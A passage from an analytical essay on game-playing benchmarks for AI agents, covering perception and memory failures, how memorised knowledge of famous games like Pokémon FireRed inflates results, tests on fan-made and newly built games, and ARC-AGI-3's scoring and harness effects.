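That was strong evidence that models could fail at long tasks even when they did not have to read a screen, but newer models perform better. According to Epoch AI's updated *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, frontier models have averaged above the median human since the release of GPT-6 Astra, and have occasionally matched the best human player. The human scores come from 13 people who each had up to 60 hours to learn the game.

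Astra's first result came partly from a single card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI removed the card in September, and Astra's published score comes from the version without it.

The newer models also learn during the test. Epoch AI measures this by comparing a model's score after ten attempts with its score when it has only two. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one version of the experiment, and other leading models gained two or three. An outside audit in July argued that the set-up made learning harder than necessary, for instance by not telling models when the harness was about to shorten their context. Models may therefore be better at learning than the results from either month indicate.

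A text-based test thus revealed a serious weakness in persistence and detected when that weakness shrank. Nothing comparable exists for long games played from the screen, where developers rarely repeat a run.

### Which gaps need pixels

Sorting the failures by the conditions in which they occur gives a more precise answer than asking whether text tests hide them.

| Failure | Occurs without images? | Occurs without long play? |
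|---|---|---|
| Missing or misidentifying objects | No | Yes, in questions about one frame |
| Misjudging motion on the screen | No | Yes, in questions about a few frames |
| Repeating old actions as the history grows | Not tested here | No |
| Searching the same places again | Yes, in TextWorld | No |
| Poor notes and failure to learn from attempts | Yes, in NetHack and *Earthborne Rangers* | No |
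| Knowing the right action and doing something else | Yes, in NetHack | Yes, in tasks with a single choice per turn |

Only failures of perception require pixels to detect, and sixty questions about Atari frames were enough to find them without playing a game, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a playthrough. Detecting failures of memory and exploration requires long interaction, but that interaction can be in text. The text experiments with simple choices and a small grid had already shown that the knowing-doing gap can be detected without images or a long game.

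Lists of separate text questions therefore do hide these weaknesses, because they require neither looking nor remembering, but long text games mostly do not. A game played from the screen can also measure how much the failures hurt play when they occur together, which separate questions cannot. A model that gets 69% of motion questions right might still play well if it noticed its errors and corrected them on the next turn. In the games that Fu and colleagues examined, however, about 70% of misreadings led directly to a bad action.

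## How much models already know about famous games

Pixel-only play stops the harness from giving the model facts such as the character's position, but the model can still use what it remembers about the game. Seeing the screen may be enough to trigger that memory, although supporters of pixel-only play regard it as hard to pass by memorising answers.

*OmniGameArena* reports a test in which a model tried to name the games in screenshots from four benchmarks. It recognised every game in lmgame-Bench and *Orak* and two thirds of those in BALROG. It recognised none of OmniGameArena's 12 games, which the researchers had built themselves.

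Keeping the choice of games secret doesn't solve the problem either. If a model's training data included guides to Zhang and colleagues' three secret games, the model can still recognise the games on screen.

### Plot, genre and practised skill

A player can bring three kinds of knowledge to a game. Memorised plot and routes are facts about that game, such as which shop has a certain parcel and which road leads there. Genre knowledge applies to many games. For example, keys open doors, enemies do damage, and it helps to talk to everyone in a role-playing game. Practised skill is being good at an activity, such as steering through gaps or planning moves in a puzzle, even in a game the player knows nothing about.

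A model can't rely on memorised plot or routes in a newly built game, but it can still use genre knowledge and skills learned from other games. The model in OmniGameArena's test could not name any of the new games, yet it described how half of them worked. This was probably genre knowledge, since a course full of obstacles looks like an obstacle race even in a new game. In *lmgame-Bench*, Hu and colleagues found that RL on the puzzle games *Sokoban* and *Tetris* improved a model's play in other games and its results on Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks.

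Memorised plot and routes come closest to contamination, because they give away the solution, but how much they help depends on the game. Hu and colleagues showed models shuffled frames from the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and asked for the right order. A few models did moderately well, but they were not reliably the better players. Remembering a level doesn't tell the player when to jump. In the courtroom drama *Ace Attorney*, the player has to choose the right piece of evidence, so a remembered transcript contains the answer. Models whose output was closer to fans' transcripts scored higher, but the link disappeared when the researchers masked names, reworded the text and made the models reason before answering.

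### A quiz on 34 little-known adventure games

*FlashAdventure* (2025) tests both what models know about its games and how they play them. Its 34 browser games include detective stories and escape rooms, and have no strict time limits. The agent sees only screenshots and has 1,000 steps to complete each story. The best agents completed two games. People completed the story in 51% of their attempts within 1,000 steps, and in 97% with no limit.

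To check for contamination from training data, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ten questions about five of the games, such as what the combination of a padlock was. Claude got none right, and GPT-4o gave partly correct answers to three. For instance, GPT-4o correctly said that a boy stands in the main street of a Sherlock Holmes game and that the player can get a newspaper, but it suggested buying the paper in a shop, when the player has to get it from the boy.

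GPT-4o also knew something about a tent in an escape game, but it did not act on this when it played. The player can enter the tent to find a sheet of paper. This is another example of the knowing-doing gap, although GPT-4o may have been guessing. A model could easily guess that a player can enter a tent, or that a job earns money, which was the subject of another of the three answers.

The opposite result is more informative. Claude could not answer any of the questions, but it did the right thing in four of the seven situations that it reached in play. It must have worked those out from the screen or from general knowledge. (A quiz can also miss knowledge, since a model might fail to recall a fact from a written question and remember it when it sees the scene.)

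In another, more direct test of how much a walkthrough helps, researchers turned complete walkthroughs into hints and gave them to Claude 3.7 Sonnet during play. In the Sherlock Holmes game, Claude reached one milestone in 1,000 turns without hints and completed every milestone in 758 turns with them. In *Computer Office Escape*, where the player has to match visual patterns, it failed to reach the first milestone even with a hint every 50 turns. Knowing the solution therefore helps much more when the difficulty is deciding what to do next than when it is reading the screen.

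### The first badge in *FireRed*

Pokémon is mostly a game of deciding what to do next, and people have written far more about it than about any of those browser games. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed* from raw screenshots, but published no protocol. In July 2026, the blogger Qingze Hu tried to reproduce the result with a harness of about 800 lines of code and a Chinese fan translation of the game (*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5*).

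On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could only press buttons and rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, the harness replaced the conversation so far with a summary that the model had written. The model had no map, game-memory data, route planner or critic. Hu instructed it, "Do NOT rely on your memorized knowledge of Pokemon games", and told it to trust only the screen and its notes.

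Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. At the 2,000-turn limit, it had three Pokémon and was heading to Mt. Moon. This is good evidence that the model can play the opening of the game from screenshots with very little help.

The run is weaker evidence about the rest of the game, which Hu expects to take tens of thousands of turns. Hu puts a human playthrough at 25 hours, and the run advanced the in-game clock by 19 minutes. At that rate, finishing would take about 158,000 turns and cost about $5,800. But Hu later estimated that the run had covered a tenth of the main story, which would bring the total to 20,000 turns and $735.

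The clock also gives reason to doubt Hu's statement that the game kept running while the model was thinking. The session lasted six and three-quarter hours and, according to the prompt given to the model, the game only advances when the model acts, so the game probably stood still for most of that time. This matters little in a turn-based game, but the run shouldn't count as evidence of real-time play.

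Hu found in the logs that the model knew the story in advance. At turn 78, just after choosing its first Pokémon, it wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and challenge it to a battle, and that it should then go north to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" from the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. It did not receive the parcel until turn 219. The model also used the English names of places that the screen showed only in Chinese.

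The model wrote the parcel's name in its notes before the name had appeared on the screen, so it must have learned the name in training. This finding doesn't depend on a model's account of its own reasoning, which is often unreliable.

The instruction not to use remembered knowledge had a loophole, because the model was allowed to trust its notes and had written what it remembered into them. Hu adds that no prompt could exclude prior knowledge entirely, because even recognising a dialogue box or a health bar requires it. Joel Zhang had used a similar instruction in the second Gemini run on *Pokémon Blue*, telling the model to act as a complete newcomer. *Gemini 2.5* acknowledges that this may have hurt the model's play in a few places by suppressing useful common knowledge.

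Hu concludes that "a clean input channel is not a clean knowledge state". The logs establish this for *FireRed*, but they don't show how much the knowledge helped, since a player who didn't know the plot would also have found the shop eventually. Measuring the benefit requires comparing the run with one in which the model knows less.

### *Crystal*, Kimi K3 and *Sapphire*

Hu made several such comparisons. In the first, Fable 5 played a Chinese version of *Pokémon Crystal* in the same harness. It spent 763 turns, restarting several times, and never got past Route 29, the first stretch of road. It correctly identified that the player can jump down the ledges there but not climb back up, and it recorded the gaps it had tried. Hu argues that its memory of *Crystal* contained the broad objectives but not the kind of detail it had relied on in *FireRed*.

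This argument is weak. *Crystal* is also a famous game with many guides, and Hu used the same run both to judge how well the model remembered the game and as the result that memory is supposed to explain. Hu rules out vision as the cause because the same model played both games, but *Crystal* has a smaller, coarser picture, so ledges and gaps may be harder to see. One difficult stretch of road could also stop a run for reasons unrelated to the rest of the game.

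The second comparison changed the model instead of the game. Hu's *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone* describes a run on the same copy of *FireRed* by Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. K3 also predicted that a shop clerk would hand over Oak's Parcel, but it did not know the map and found its way by trial and error. After 1,999 turns it was halfway through Viridian Forest, which Fable 5 had reached by about turn 700.

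Knowing the plot was evidently not enough to make K3 fast. Its poor knowledge of the map held it back, and so did a mistake in its notes. At one point it rewrote them and left out that it had delivered the parcel, then walked back to repeat the errand. In *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness*, Hu estimates that this mistake wasted roughly 470 turns, almost a quarter of the run.

In August, Fable 5 played a Chinese version of *Pokémon Sapphire*, another well-documented game. Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* reports that the model won the first badge at about turn 1,110 and again wrote down the plot in advance. For example, before it entered a wood, it predicted that it would meet a criminal gang and a researcher there. It believed throughout that it was playing *Pokémon Ruby*, a nearly identical game with a different gang, and never used the screen to check. The mistake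 did no harm, and the model remembered enough to get through the early game.

### The same model in a fan-made game

The most useful comparison in Hu's *The Brave Wanderer* is with *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a fan-made game that appeared in Spanish in January 2026. The player is a recruit in the criminal organisation that is the enemy in the official games. Hu assumes that the game is essentially absent from Fable 5's training data. Hu did not check this with a quiz, but the assumption is plausible because *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) found that models know far less about fan-made Pokémon games than about official ones.

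Fable 5 again had 2,000 turns. The table compares the run with the one on *FireRed*.

| Measure | *FireRed* | *Team Rocket Edition* |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in human playing time (Hu's estimate) | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Uses of the word "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Output tokens | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Repeated frames | 8% | 11% |
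| Updates to the notes | 68 | 66 |

The model made about a third as much progress and generated 80% more tokens. It kept notes as regularly as before, and few of its screens were repeats, so it wasn't standing still. It mainly had trouble finding its way. At turn 456 it stood in front of a building with a red roof and a Poké Ball emblem, remarked that it looked like a healing centre, and walked on. At turn 1,570 it received an errand at the healing centre on that island. Near the end of the run it was still writing guesses about where the centre was.

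The model knew enough about the genre to recognise the building and understand the errand, but it didn't know the route. It may have relied partly on remembered maps to navigate *FireRed*. The difference could also be due to the fan-made game's map, which Hu says is more confusing. The first mission takes place in a warehouse maze that is much harder to get through than the first town in *FireRed*.

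Some of the figures are also less striking than they look. Hu counted the word "blocked" in the model's writing because the harness did not record collisions. The model wrote much more in the fan-made game, so the word would have appeared more often anyway. The raw count more than tripled, but the rate per thousand output tokens less than doubled, from about 0.51 to 0.98. The estimates of human playing time are Hu's own, and no human player tested them.

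The claim that both runs used the same harness is also uncertain. After the *FireRed* run, Hu removed the checklist of what the notes should contain, and later the advice to keep button sequences short. The post on the fan-made game doesn't give the harness version. If that run used the newer version, *Sapphire* is the better comparison because it did too. Fable 5 generated 34% more tokens in *Sapphire* than in *FireRed*, so its increase from *Sapphire* to the fan-made game was also about 34%, well below the 80% increase from *FireRed*. The gap in progress would remain, since Fable 5 got further in *Sapphire* than in *FireRed*.

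The two games don't cleanly separate knowing the map from not knowing it, because the player's base in the fan-made game is a warehouse taken from *FireRed*, and the model recalled that the original had doors with passwords. Both games were Chinese translations, so the language of the screen doesn't explain the difference between them, although a faulty translation in one could.

Each of these results comes from a single run by one blogger. Hu published the code, the logs and every frame of the *FireRed* run, so other people can check it, but nobody knows how much a second run would differ. The parcel in the notes is solid evidence that Fable 5 remembers *FireRed*. The figure of a third is a first estimate of how much such knowledge helps, and an unknown part of it comes from the harder map.

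### Rearranging a familiar map

Hu proposes to remove the difference between the games by using *FireRed* itself and secretly changing its geography. The graphics, characters and rules would stay the same, but a town the model expects to the north would be somewhere else. A model that navigates by what it sees should still find its way, while one that relies on memory will go the wrong way.

A convincing version of this test needs more than a shuffled map. Signs and characters that give directions have to match the new layout, or the game itself will mislead the player. The player also still has to be able to get every item before reaching the obstacle that requires it. And the new map may be harder for everyone, including a player who remembers nothing. People who have never played *FireRed* could show how much harder it is. If *M* is the model's average progress, *P* is theirs, and the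 subscripts stand for the original and the rearranged map, the effect of memory is roughly

(*M*_original − *M*_rearranged) − (*P*_original − *P*_rearranged).

With several runs on each map, this would be much better evidence than the comparison with the fan-made game. It would still combine two effects, because rearranging a map removes the benefit of knowing the original and also makes that knowledge misleading.

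Misleading memories can make a model play worse. In *FireRed*, the player has to bring tea to a thirsty guard, but the tea doesn't exist in the original games. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly concluded that it needed the tea while playing *Blue* and spent many hours looking for it. Park and colleagues observed something similar when o3-mini played *Pokémon Red*. It kept walking down, apparently because it was wrong about where the exit was, and scored 0. An agent in a rearranged game might therefore do worse than one with no knowledge of Pokémon.

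As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a run on a rearranged Pokémon map. Hu announced it as the next experiment in the series, but had not posted it by early September. Rearranging a map poses little technical difficulty. Game Rant's *Pokemon Emerald Mod Randomizes Entire Map* describes a fan modification that changes where every door and exit in *Pokémon Emerald* leads, so that a player may enter a healing centre and come out of a random building elsewhere. Any player would notice these changes at once, though, and Hu's test needs a map that looks ordinary, which takes more work to design.

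Changing only the appearance of a game is easier but may achieve little. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models played several disguised versions of tic-tac-toe. The simplest version replaced X and O with B and W and left out the game's name. The models played about as well as before and often named the game in their written reasoning, having recognised it from its rules. A test has to change the facts that the model remembers, which in Pokémon include the map.

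Two text benchmarks from October 2026 take a similar approach with rules instead of maps. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) uses games with hidden rules, some of which deliberately contradict what players would expect from other games. In *SciGame* (2026), models try to discover scientific laws, either real or altered. Prior knowledge helped with the real laws and seemed to hinder models with the altered ones. The best model met the strict success standard in only 16.7% of attempts on one set of altered laws and 1.7% on another. These low scores may be partly because the altered laws are harder to fit to the data, the same problem as with a rearranged map that is harder for everyone. Neither benchmark involves reading a screen, so they support the reasoning behind Hu's proposal but don't show what would happen in a game played from pixels.

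### People use prior knowledge too

Human players also rely on prior knowledge. They were about ten times slower in the redrawn platform game, where ladders no longer looked like ladders. A test that removed all prior knowledge would be a poor measure of how people or machines handle ordinary tasks.

The reply works well for genre knowledge and practised skill, which help in many games and which human players also have. It works less well for memorised plot and routes, which help in only one game. Whether such memorised knowledge is a fault in a test depends on what the researchers want to conclude from the test.

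In a test of whether a system can finish *FireRed*, using remembered routes is legitimate. It also gives the system no unfair advantage over speedrunners, who have memorised their games far more thoroughly than ordinary players. A comparison with people who are new to the game is unfair, because the model has in effect read a guide that they haven't.

Memorised knowledge also distorts comparisons between models when one remembers more than another. Fable 5 got much further than Kimi K3 in *FireRed*, but the result doesn't show how much of the lead came from playing better rather than remembering the map better. A short quiz on each game, published with the scores, would at least show when one model knows a game better than another. A score from a famous game can also seriously mislead researchers who want to predict how an agent will behave in a place that nobody has described, even if they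 strictly limit the agent's input.

Remembering a game can let a model pass some tests of perception without reading the screen. For example, a model that remembers an exit at the bottom of a room can walk out without seeing the door. It would still have to read the screen to reach a parcel, even if it knew where the parcel was.

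## Tests on new, fan-made and generated games

To limit the effect of memorised game knowledge, researchers have tested agents on games that are secret, obscure, very recent, newly built or generated by a program. But none of these games stays unfamiliar for long, and an agent may score low only because the game is hard.

### Where unfamiliar games come from

Keeping a benchmark's games secret offers little protection if the games have already been published, as with the three secret games in VideoGameBench. It works better for games that outsiders have never seen, such as the hidden ones in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games.

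Fan-made games are a cheap alternative to building new ones. Hobbyists give a commercial game a new plot and map, and the result can be as long as the original but have far fewer player-written guides. A model is therefore less likely to have been trained on the answers, but this advantage lasts only until someone describes the game publicly. *GameBoyWorlds*, which uses two fan-made Pokémon games, explains where the player of *Pokémon Brown* gets the first Pokémon, so a model trained on the paper could know this in advance.

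A new commercial game is unfamiliar to any model whose training data ends before its release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. Because the game is a sequel, the model could still benefit from training data about the first game. Later models will also have been trained on guides to the second.

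Researchers can also build games themselves, or have a program generate them. *GVGAI-LLM*, a 2025 benchmark for language models, uses a system in which a whole arcade game is a short text file. The file has four parts:

- the objects in the game and how each one moves
- the symbols that stand for these objects in a level map
- what happens when two objects touch
- the conditions for winning and losing

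Changing one line, so that touching a key kills the player instead of opening a door, creates a game with different rules, and a new map creates a new level. Researchers can therefore quickly replace games that models may have trained on. The benchmark gives the model each scene as a grid of text characters, so it tests reasoning about new rules but not play from the screen. Even with text input, the models of 2025 made many spatial and logical errors.

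Generated games lose their value as tests in a different way from single games. A developer with access to the generator, or a good imitation of it, can produce thousands of similar games and train an agent on them. The agent will then be familiar with the style, typical rules and usual tricks of the next game, even though the game itself is new. Coding agents can now invent more varied games, as they did for Aggarwal and Welleck's minigames, which makes both unfamiliar tests and practice material for them easier to produce.

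### A quiz on *Pokémon Brown* and *Pokémon Prism*

The long test in *GameBoyWorlds*, from September 2026, uses *Pokémon Brown* and *Pokémon Prism*, two fan-made games with their own regions and some new mechanics. The researchers first tested models' knowledge by asking them how to progress through each game. The models were nearly perfect on *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Crystal* but got less than 30% right on the fan-made games.

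GPT-5, for example, knew that the player gets past the thirsty guards outside Saffron City in *Red* by buying a drink from a vending machine on the roof of a department store in another city. A person would have to discover this by chance. Some of the correct answers about *Brown* and *Prism* may be guesses, because both games keep the usual eight gyms and Elite Four.

The researchers then had Gemini 3.6 Flash play using a harness with three levels of planning, a memory, and tools for mapping and navigation. The harness read nothing from the emulator's memory and contained no facts about the game.

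On the first frame of *Red*, the agent already planned to make the professor appear by walking out of town. Within 100 rounds it had chosen a Pokémon, beaten its rival, reached the next city, collected the parcel and walked back to the laboratory. There its memory failed, and it kept trying to choose a first Pokémon although it already had one.

In *Pokémon Brown*, the agent left the house and talked to people in the other houses. The professor is in the next town to the south, but the agent never tried to leave the starting town in its first 100 steps, and it then got stuck in a loop. The results for the other pair of games were similar. The agent got its first Pokémon soon after the start of *Crystal* but got none in *Prism*.

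*GameBoyWorlds* attributes the contrast to memorised knowledge. The agent's plan on the first frame of *Red* is strong evidence that such knowledge guided it, since nothing on the screen could have suggested that plan. But the openings also differ in difficulty. In *Red* the laboratory is in the starting town and the professor steps in as soon as the player tries to leave, whereas in *Brown* the player has to find another town first. Someone who knew neither game would probably also be slower in *Brown*. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from each cause.

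### Five hundred short tasks

The other half of *GameBoyWorlds* consists of 500 tasks that don't require long plans, 50 in each of ten games from five series: *Pokémon*, *Zelda*, *Bomberman*, the detective adventure *Deja Vu* and the menu-controlled role-playing game *Sword of Hope*. The agent might have to talk to a farmer, use a potion on a certain Pokémon or trigger a switch with a bomb. It sees the greyscale screen and presses one button at a time, up to 75 times. Each press advances the game by just under a third of a second, and then the game pauses until the next press.

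For each task, a researcher played from the starting point to the goal and saved the part of the screen that showed success, such as a message box. The agent succeeds when that part of its screen matches the saved picture almost exactly. The researchers' playthroughs show that every task is possible, but not how many tasks a person new to the game would complete in 75 presses.

Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, with 49.3%. The models handled menus fairly well but often failed to walk up to a character or object and interact with it, typically because they misjudged positions on the screen or lined themselves up badly. In *Deja Vu*, where the player first picks a command such as "open" and then clicks on an object, no model passed more than 22% of the tasks. GPT-5 mini passed 84% in *Bomberman Pocket*.

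The other models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open ones, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-VL-30B. The three commercial models, which *GameBoyWorlds* calls "frontier models", are smaller, cheaper versions, and far stronger models existed by September 2026. The paper's conclusion that even frontier models can't play through games like *Pokémon* without human-made aids is too broad. Fable 5 had already finished *FireRed* from screenshots, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also did, on a public stream with a vision-only harness. *FireRed* is a famous game, so those runs don't show that the same models would finish *Brown*. Fable 5's slower progress in *Team Rocket Edition* suggests that unfamiliar games are harder for strong models too, though Fable 5 did not stay stuck in the first town.

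The short tasks also give some evidence about whether familiarity with a game matters. Gemma passed 38.8% of the tasks in *Pokémon Red* and 36.0% in *Crystal*, but 66.0% in *Sword of Hope 2*, which far fewer people have played or written about. The tasks differ, with many more menus in *Sword of Hope 2*, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but familiarity with *Pokémon* evidently didn't help much.

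*GameBoyWorlds* was designed mainly to find out whether an agent can make an unfamiliar game familiar by itself. The agent may practise freely in the first game of each series, without demonstrations, guides or game-specific rewards, and then attempts tasks in that game and another from the series. The researchers tried three methods with Gemma, which averaged 40.7% without practice:

- In the first, a network learned to predict the next screen, so that the agent could compare the likely results of its actions. The predictions were too inaccurate, and scores fell slightly.
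- In the second, the agent invented tasks, attempted them, judged its own success and trained on the runs it approved. Its average fell to 22.6%, and its score in *Red* to 8.2%, probably because it misjudged which attempts had succeeded.
- In the third, an RL agent earned rewards for reaching screens unlike earlier ones, and Gemma wrote a guide based on what it had found. The average rose to 41.5%. *Bomberman Pocket* went from 72% to 88%, but several other games got worse.

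Even the best method therefore barely replaced the knowledge that models get from other people's guides.

### Twelve games that the model could not name

*OmniGameArena*, published in June 2026, introduces twelve games built with Unreal Engine 5, including obstacle courses, a shooter, an escape puzzle and games about delivering orders. Seven are for one player, three set two agents against each other, and two require cooperation. The researchers searched the web beforehand to make sure the names, rules and scoring events did not already appear online. The levels and rules are new, though some of the scenery and objects come from a public marketplace.

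The model recognised none of these games but described the rules of half of them. It described the rules of every game in the older benchmarks BALROG, lmgame-Bench and *Orak*, which *OmniGameArena* takes as a sign that the rules had leaked into training data. But if the model could work out the rules of new games from pictures, it could have done the same with many of the older ones. The name test is therefore better evidence of memory than the rules test, although both percentages are imprecise because they come from one model and 6 to 12 games per benchmark.

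On first attempts at the seven single-player games, GPT-5.5 averaged about 0.43 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged about 0.37, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, averaged about 0.16. No model led in every game. In an exploration game, for example, Opus 4.6 found 84% of the hidden triggers, while GPT-5.5 found 58%. In the three-dimensional obstacle course, the best model covered only a fifth of the distance on average. All these games were equally new to the models, so the large differences in scores between games must have come from what each game required.

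*OmniGameArena* measures how an agent performs once a game is no longer new to it. The agent plays several times, and then a second language model reads the recordings, lists the failures and writes up to 1,200 tokens of advice for the next round. A third model rejects advice that only describes a memorised map. If a round's score falls below half of the best so far, the process returns to the advice that produced the best score.

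Four of the leading agents went through this process, and all did better than on their first attempts. They usually did best in a middle round, not the last. The researchers also tested the advice on altered versions of each task and found that a large gain on the original did not guarantee a gain on the altered version. An agent that improves by retrying may therefore be learning one course rather than how to run obstacle courses in general, even when a judge is checking for this.

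### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, relies least on prior knowledge. It has 135 small games, each a series of levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The official test prompt says little more than that the model is playing a game and should win.

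The designers excluded letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green meaning "go". A player can still use basic ideas about objects, shapes, gravity and creatures that pursue goals. To check that two games differed enough, the designers looked for a single program that solved both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If they found one, the games were probably too similar.

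The games in ARC-AGI-3 wait for the player, and the models receive each grid as text, so the benchmark tests how models handle new games without time pressure and almost without vision. The live minigames and *OmniGameArena* come closer to combining novelty, real-time play and vision.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs, not only on whether it finishes. If a person of slightly above-median skill needs *h* actions for a level and the agent needs *a*, then the agent's score for the level is

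*S* = (*h* / *a*)².

An agent that beats the human count can earn a small, capped bonus. An unfinished level scores 0. Later levels count more, with level *l* having weight *l*, so the score for a game with *n* levels is

*E* = (1 × *S*₁ + 2 × *S*₂ + … + *n* × *S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*),

and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed.

This formula makes low scores look lower. An agent that finishes every level with twice as many actions as a person gets 25%. One that finishes just the first of five levels, with four times as many actions as a person, gets (1/4)² / 15, or about 0.4%. GPT-5.5 scored about the same (0.43%) in the spring of 2026, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The models had clearly not learned the games, though these scores don't mean that they accomplished nothing.

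ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and records of the two models' reasoning. AI coding agents did the analysis, and a person then checked their findings. The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. For example, Opus 4.7 saw that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but never concluded that it should turn the container to match the target and then dip it.

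The models also mistook the new games for old ones, including *Tetris*, *Frogger* and *Pong*. GPT-5.5 treated one game as *Breakout* and wasted its actions testing that idea. Early success could also mislead the models. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. It kept a version of this assumption in the second level and never recovered.

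### From under 1% to 100%

By November, the leading models had nearly solved the benchmark. The table shows how OpenAI's models did on the 55 "semi-private" games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
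| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | – | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists the November scores, including 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, but not the harness used. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter. The highest official score in July was Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew beyond 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work the game out again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletions, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,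 and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in better scores for its own model, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, which keeps only what the model writes in its visible notes, and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. The games and the model were the same, so Astra's lower scores came from losing information between turns, not from an inability to understand new games. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as an equal test for all providers and argues that a truly general system should do well with it. That is reasonable if the aim is to test note-taking, but a single score from this harness shouldn't be read as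 a measure of how well a model handles novelty.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses.

A harness can also include its designers' knowledge of particular games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that researchers built using three public games and then tried on others. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reported 99% on all the public games with unchanged Claude models. The models wrote each game's rules as a program, tested it against what happened in the game, and used it to plan. When a game's score was below 80, a stronger model played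 it again and the higher score counted. The result is impressive, but the games had been public for months.

### How hidden games become familiar

ARC Prize treats its 25 public games as a demonstration and leaves them out of the official scores. It has released software that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions. The other 110 games are split equally between the semi-private set and a set for a competition. Entries in that competition run offline so that no outside company sees its games.

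ARC Prize calls these games "semi-private" because, to test a commercial model, it has to send them to the company that runs the model. It requires these companies not to retain the data, but acknowledges in its testing policy that some of it may leak over time, and plans to replace the benchmark about once a year. It also compares scores on the public and semi-private games, because a narrowing gap could mean that the hidden games have leaked.

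That warning sign is hard to interpret. The testing policy says that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, while *ARC-AGI-3* says they are easier. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones fit the second statement. Once models score close to 100% on both sets, the gap disappears whether or not anything has leaked.

Keeping a test's games hidden doesn't stop developers from training models on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* says this probably happened to its two predecessors, which consisted of still puzzles on coloured grids. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning, so that the hidden puzzles resemble ones the model has practised. As evidence, the paper quotes the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received a puzzle as plain numbers and correctly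 translated them into the benchmark's colours, although the prompt named neither the colours nor the benchmark. This shows that the model knew the format, but not that anyone deliberately trained it on imitations, which the paper leaves open.

The same thing could have contributed to the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores, because ARC Prize publishes replays, and people and agents had played the games more than a million times by spring. The offline competition offers a partial check, since leaks through a commercial model's servers can't explain its results. Faisal reports that a team called Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%, but the entrants built their systems for this benchmark and could practise on games like it.

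### Unfamiliar or simply hard?

Testing people who are new to a game shows whether it can be learned at all. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept it only if at least two finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that every game met this standard. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set. In spring, ordinary people were therefore far ahead of the models on games that neither had seen. But a game can be easy for people and hard for a model for reasons other than novelty, such as small graphics or a harness that doesn't retain earlier information.

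A better control gives the model the knowledge it lacks. For *Pokémon Brown*, researchers could write a short guide to the plot and the map, about as detailed as what the model already knows about *Red*. They would run the same agent several times in *Brown* without the guide, in *Brown*, with it, and in *Red* with an equivalent guide. If *B*₀, *B*₁ and *R*₁ are the average numbers of milestones in these three conditions, the gap between the games splits into two parts:

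*R*₁ − *B*₀ = (*B*₁ − *B*₀) + (*R*₁ − *B*₁).

The first bracket is the effect of not knowing the game. The second is the difference in difficulty that remains when the agent has a guide to both games. Suppose the agent reaches four milestones in *Red*, none in *Brown* and three in *Brown* with the guide. Three quarters of the gap would come from missing knowledge. If the guide made no difference, either *Brown* would be harder for this agent or the agent would be bad at using guides. Asking the agent a few questions about the guide during play could help distinguish these explanations.

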